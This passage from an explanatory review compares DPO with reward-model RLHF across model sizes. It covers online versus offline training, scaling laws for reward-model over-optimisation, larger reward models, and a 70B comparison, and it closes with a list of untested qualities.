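The fault also raises doubts about the 100 runs in which no DPO variant significantly beat plain DPO. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods had the same final loss across all five seeds, which the fault would cause. Yet every method's accuracy varied between seeds, even though the test always picked the most probable token and so should have given identical models the same score. Li also says that five seeds would usually be enough to detect a one-point difference. But DPO's results varied so much between runs that a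 difference would have to be roughly eight points to pass the corrected threshold 80% of the time. All these runs used the 1.5B model, so they don't show whether a variant would help at another size.

### Does a larger policy close the gap?

DPO's disadvantage might shrink as the policy grows. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the gap between online and offline training shrinks with policy size, using policies of up to 11 billion parameters. Both kinds of training used the IPO loss, so the comparison isolates the effect of training on fresh answers. A learned preference model labelled those answers, as a reward model would in RLHF.

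Making the policy 16 times larger narrowed the gap between online and offline training on two of three tasks, but only slowly, and didn't close it. The third task showed no clear trend. A larger preference model would probably help only the online runs and widen the gap again.

The researchers also saved all the answers from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline model on them. Small policies still did much worse than with online training. Larger policies came much closer to matching it, so they seem to depend less on seeing answers in the order in which an improving policy produces them. This method still requires an online run first to generate the answers.

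In the APPS programming experiments described earlier, PPO beat iterative DPO at 7B, 13B and 34B, but its lead did not steadily grow or shrink with model size. PPO's reward in these experiments came from unit tests rather than a reward model.

### Over-optimisation

Training a policy too hard against a reward model can raise its reward while making its answers worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting one reward model play the part of the human annotators. Its labels trained a second reward model, and the policy trained against that one. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the curve

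$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ change smoothly with the size of the reward model. As an invented example, if $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.4, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and is back to zero at about 148.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it shows a similar rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They tested three losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of beta. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

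The smallest model did worst. At the same beta, it moved much further from the reference model than the larger ones, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to this, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimisation. But with weak KL constraints, most 6.9B runs still peaked after a quarter of the data, or about 23,000 pairs, and then got worse.

Answer length predicted the reward implied by the DPO policy much more strongly in the 1B model than in the 2.8B or 6.9B models. Small-scale experiments may therefore exaggerate how much DPO favours long answers in larger models.

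The training loss did not reveal the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking preference pairs predicted its win rate. Developers therefore need to judge answers generated at several points in training. The win rates are also noisy, with a sampling error of about three points on 256 prompts.

Rafailov and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether DPO or RLHF over-optimises sooner at a given size. The curve that Gao and colleagues found also fitted DPO's win rates well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ did too, so the match is weak evidence of a shared cause.

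### A larger reward model

Developers using RLHF can enlarge the reward model without enlarging the policy. Ivison and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training reward models of different sizes on UltraFeedback, then using them to train a 13B and an 8B policy with PPO. They trained the DPO models on the same pairs.

| Policy | Training | Reasoning | Coding | TruthfulQA | Safety | Average of all abilities |
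|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 13B | DPO | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 61.0 |
| | PPO, 13B reward model | 52.0 | 47.7 | 71.5 | 91.8 | 62.2 |
| | PPO, 70B reward model | 53.9 | 47.3 | 72.3 | 91.9 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 56.2 | 55.6 | 71.4 | 91.7 | 64.1 |
| | PPO, 8B reward model | 57.0 | 55.9 | 69.6 | 91.4 | 64.9 |
| | PPO, 70B reward model | 60.8 | 55.0 | 72.8 | 91.8 | 65.8 |

For the 13B policy, the 70B reward model raised GSM8K accuracy from 53.0% to 58.0% but the overall average by only 0.6 points. The GSM8K gain is uncertain. All the study's GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 problems. On a test that size, the gain would be ten problems, and each score would have a sampling error of about 3.5 points. With reward models trained on a broader mixture of datasets, going from 13B to 70B raised GSM8K accuracy by only half a point.

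A larger reward model can still change which method looks better. The Llama 3 PPO model scored lower than the DPO model on TruthfulQA when trained with the 8B reward model, but 1.4 points higher when trained with the 70B one. These are single runs with small gaps, but anyone who claims that DPO makes a model more or less truthful than RLHF should state the size of the reward model.

The 70B reward model was much better than the 13B one at picking the best of 16 answers from the 13B SFT model. The answers it picked scored 61.1 on average, compared with 56.9 for the 13B reward model's picks. After PPO training, though, the larger reward model produced only a slightly better policy, except when the training prompts matched the test. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70B reward model, the best policy reached 62%, up from 46% after SFT. A larger reward model could also help iterative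 DPO, but not plain DPO.

### A comparison at 70 billion parameters

The largest direct comparison seems to be *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on 6,766 human preference pairs. It compared DPO, PPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. Its version of REINFORCE samples four answers per prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the other three. GPT-4 models judged all three chat tests in the table.

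| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

Both reinforcement learning models scored higher than DPO on all three tests, so DPO didn't produce more appealing text here. PPO's lead was small, and on AlpacaEval 2 it could be due to chance. On Arena-Hard, REINFORCE beat PPO by 26 points, while PPO beat DPO by 6, so the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO. REINFORCE's answers were 46% longer than DPO's, and only AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length.

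The reward model had more information than DPO because it learned from separate ratings of each answer as well as from the preference pairs. A smaller experiment used more closely matched data, training DPO on pairs derived from the ratings and PPO with a reward model trained on the ratings. PPO scored 38.2 to DPO's 32.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and 49.3 to 47.7 on Arena-Hard, where the confidence intervals overlap. Both models did worse on Arena-Hard than the model before DPO or PPO training.

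The researchers also tuned the two methods unevenly, searching 6 combinations of settings for DPO and a grid of 75 for PPO, which they found more sensitive to its settings. They tried DPO only with betas of 0.01 and 0.001, well below the common setting of 0.1.

The study gives accuracy scores only for REINFORCE, which barely changed them. GSM8K went from 91.6% to 90.9%, and HumanEval, a coding test, went from 80.5% to 83.5%. Without the same scores for DPO, we can't tell whether either method was more accurate at this size.

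No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained the same model of over 30 billion parameters once with DPO and once with reward-model RLHF. Recent recipes at that size, such as Olmo 3 32B, use DPO and then RLVR.

### What nobody has tested by size

The table covers published comparisons of DPO with reinforcement learning that uses a learned reward model.

| Quality | Largest model compared | Several sizes in one study? |
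|---|---|---|
| Chat quality, rated by a language model | 70B | None found |
| Mathematics and code | 13B | None found |
| Truthfulness, multiple choice | 7B | Yes, 1.4B to 7B |
| Truthfulness, free text | 13B | None found |
| Output diversity | 8B | None found |
| Needless refusals of ordinary prompts | 7B | None found |

Only one study, by Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, compares several model sizes, and its multiple-choice test doesn't cover details that a model invents in its own text. Ivison and colleagues trained 8B and 13B policies, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size because they come from different model generations, and the smaller one is the better model.

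A proper test would train several sizes of one model family with both methods on the same preference pairs, then measure false statements, variety in meaning and refusals of harmless prompts. It would also have to vary the size of the reward model separately from that of the policy. If the two grew together, the test couldn't show which had caused a change. If the reward model stayed small, it might be too weak to train the largest policies well.
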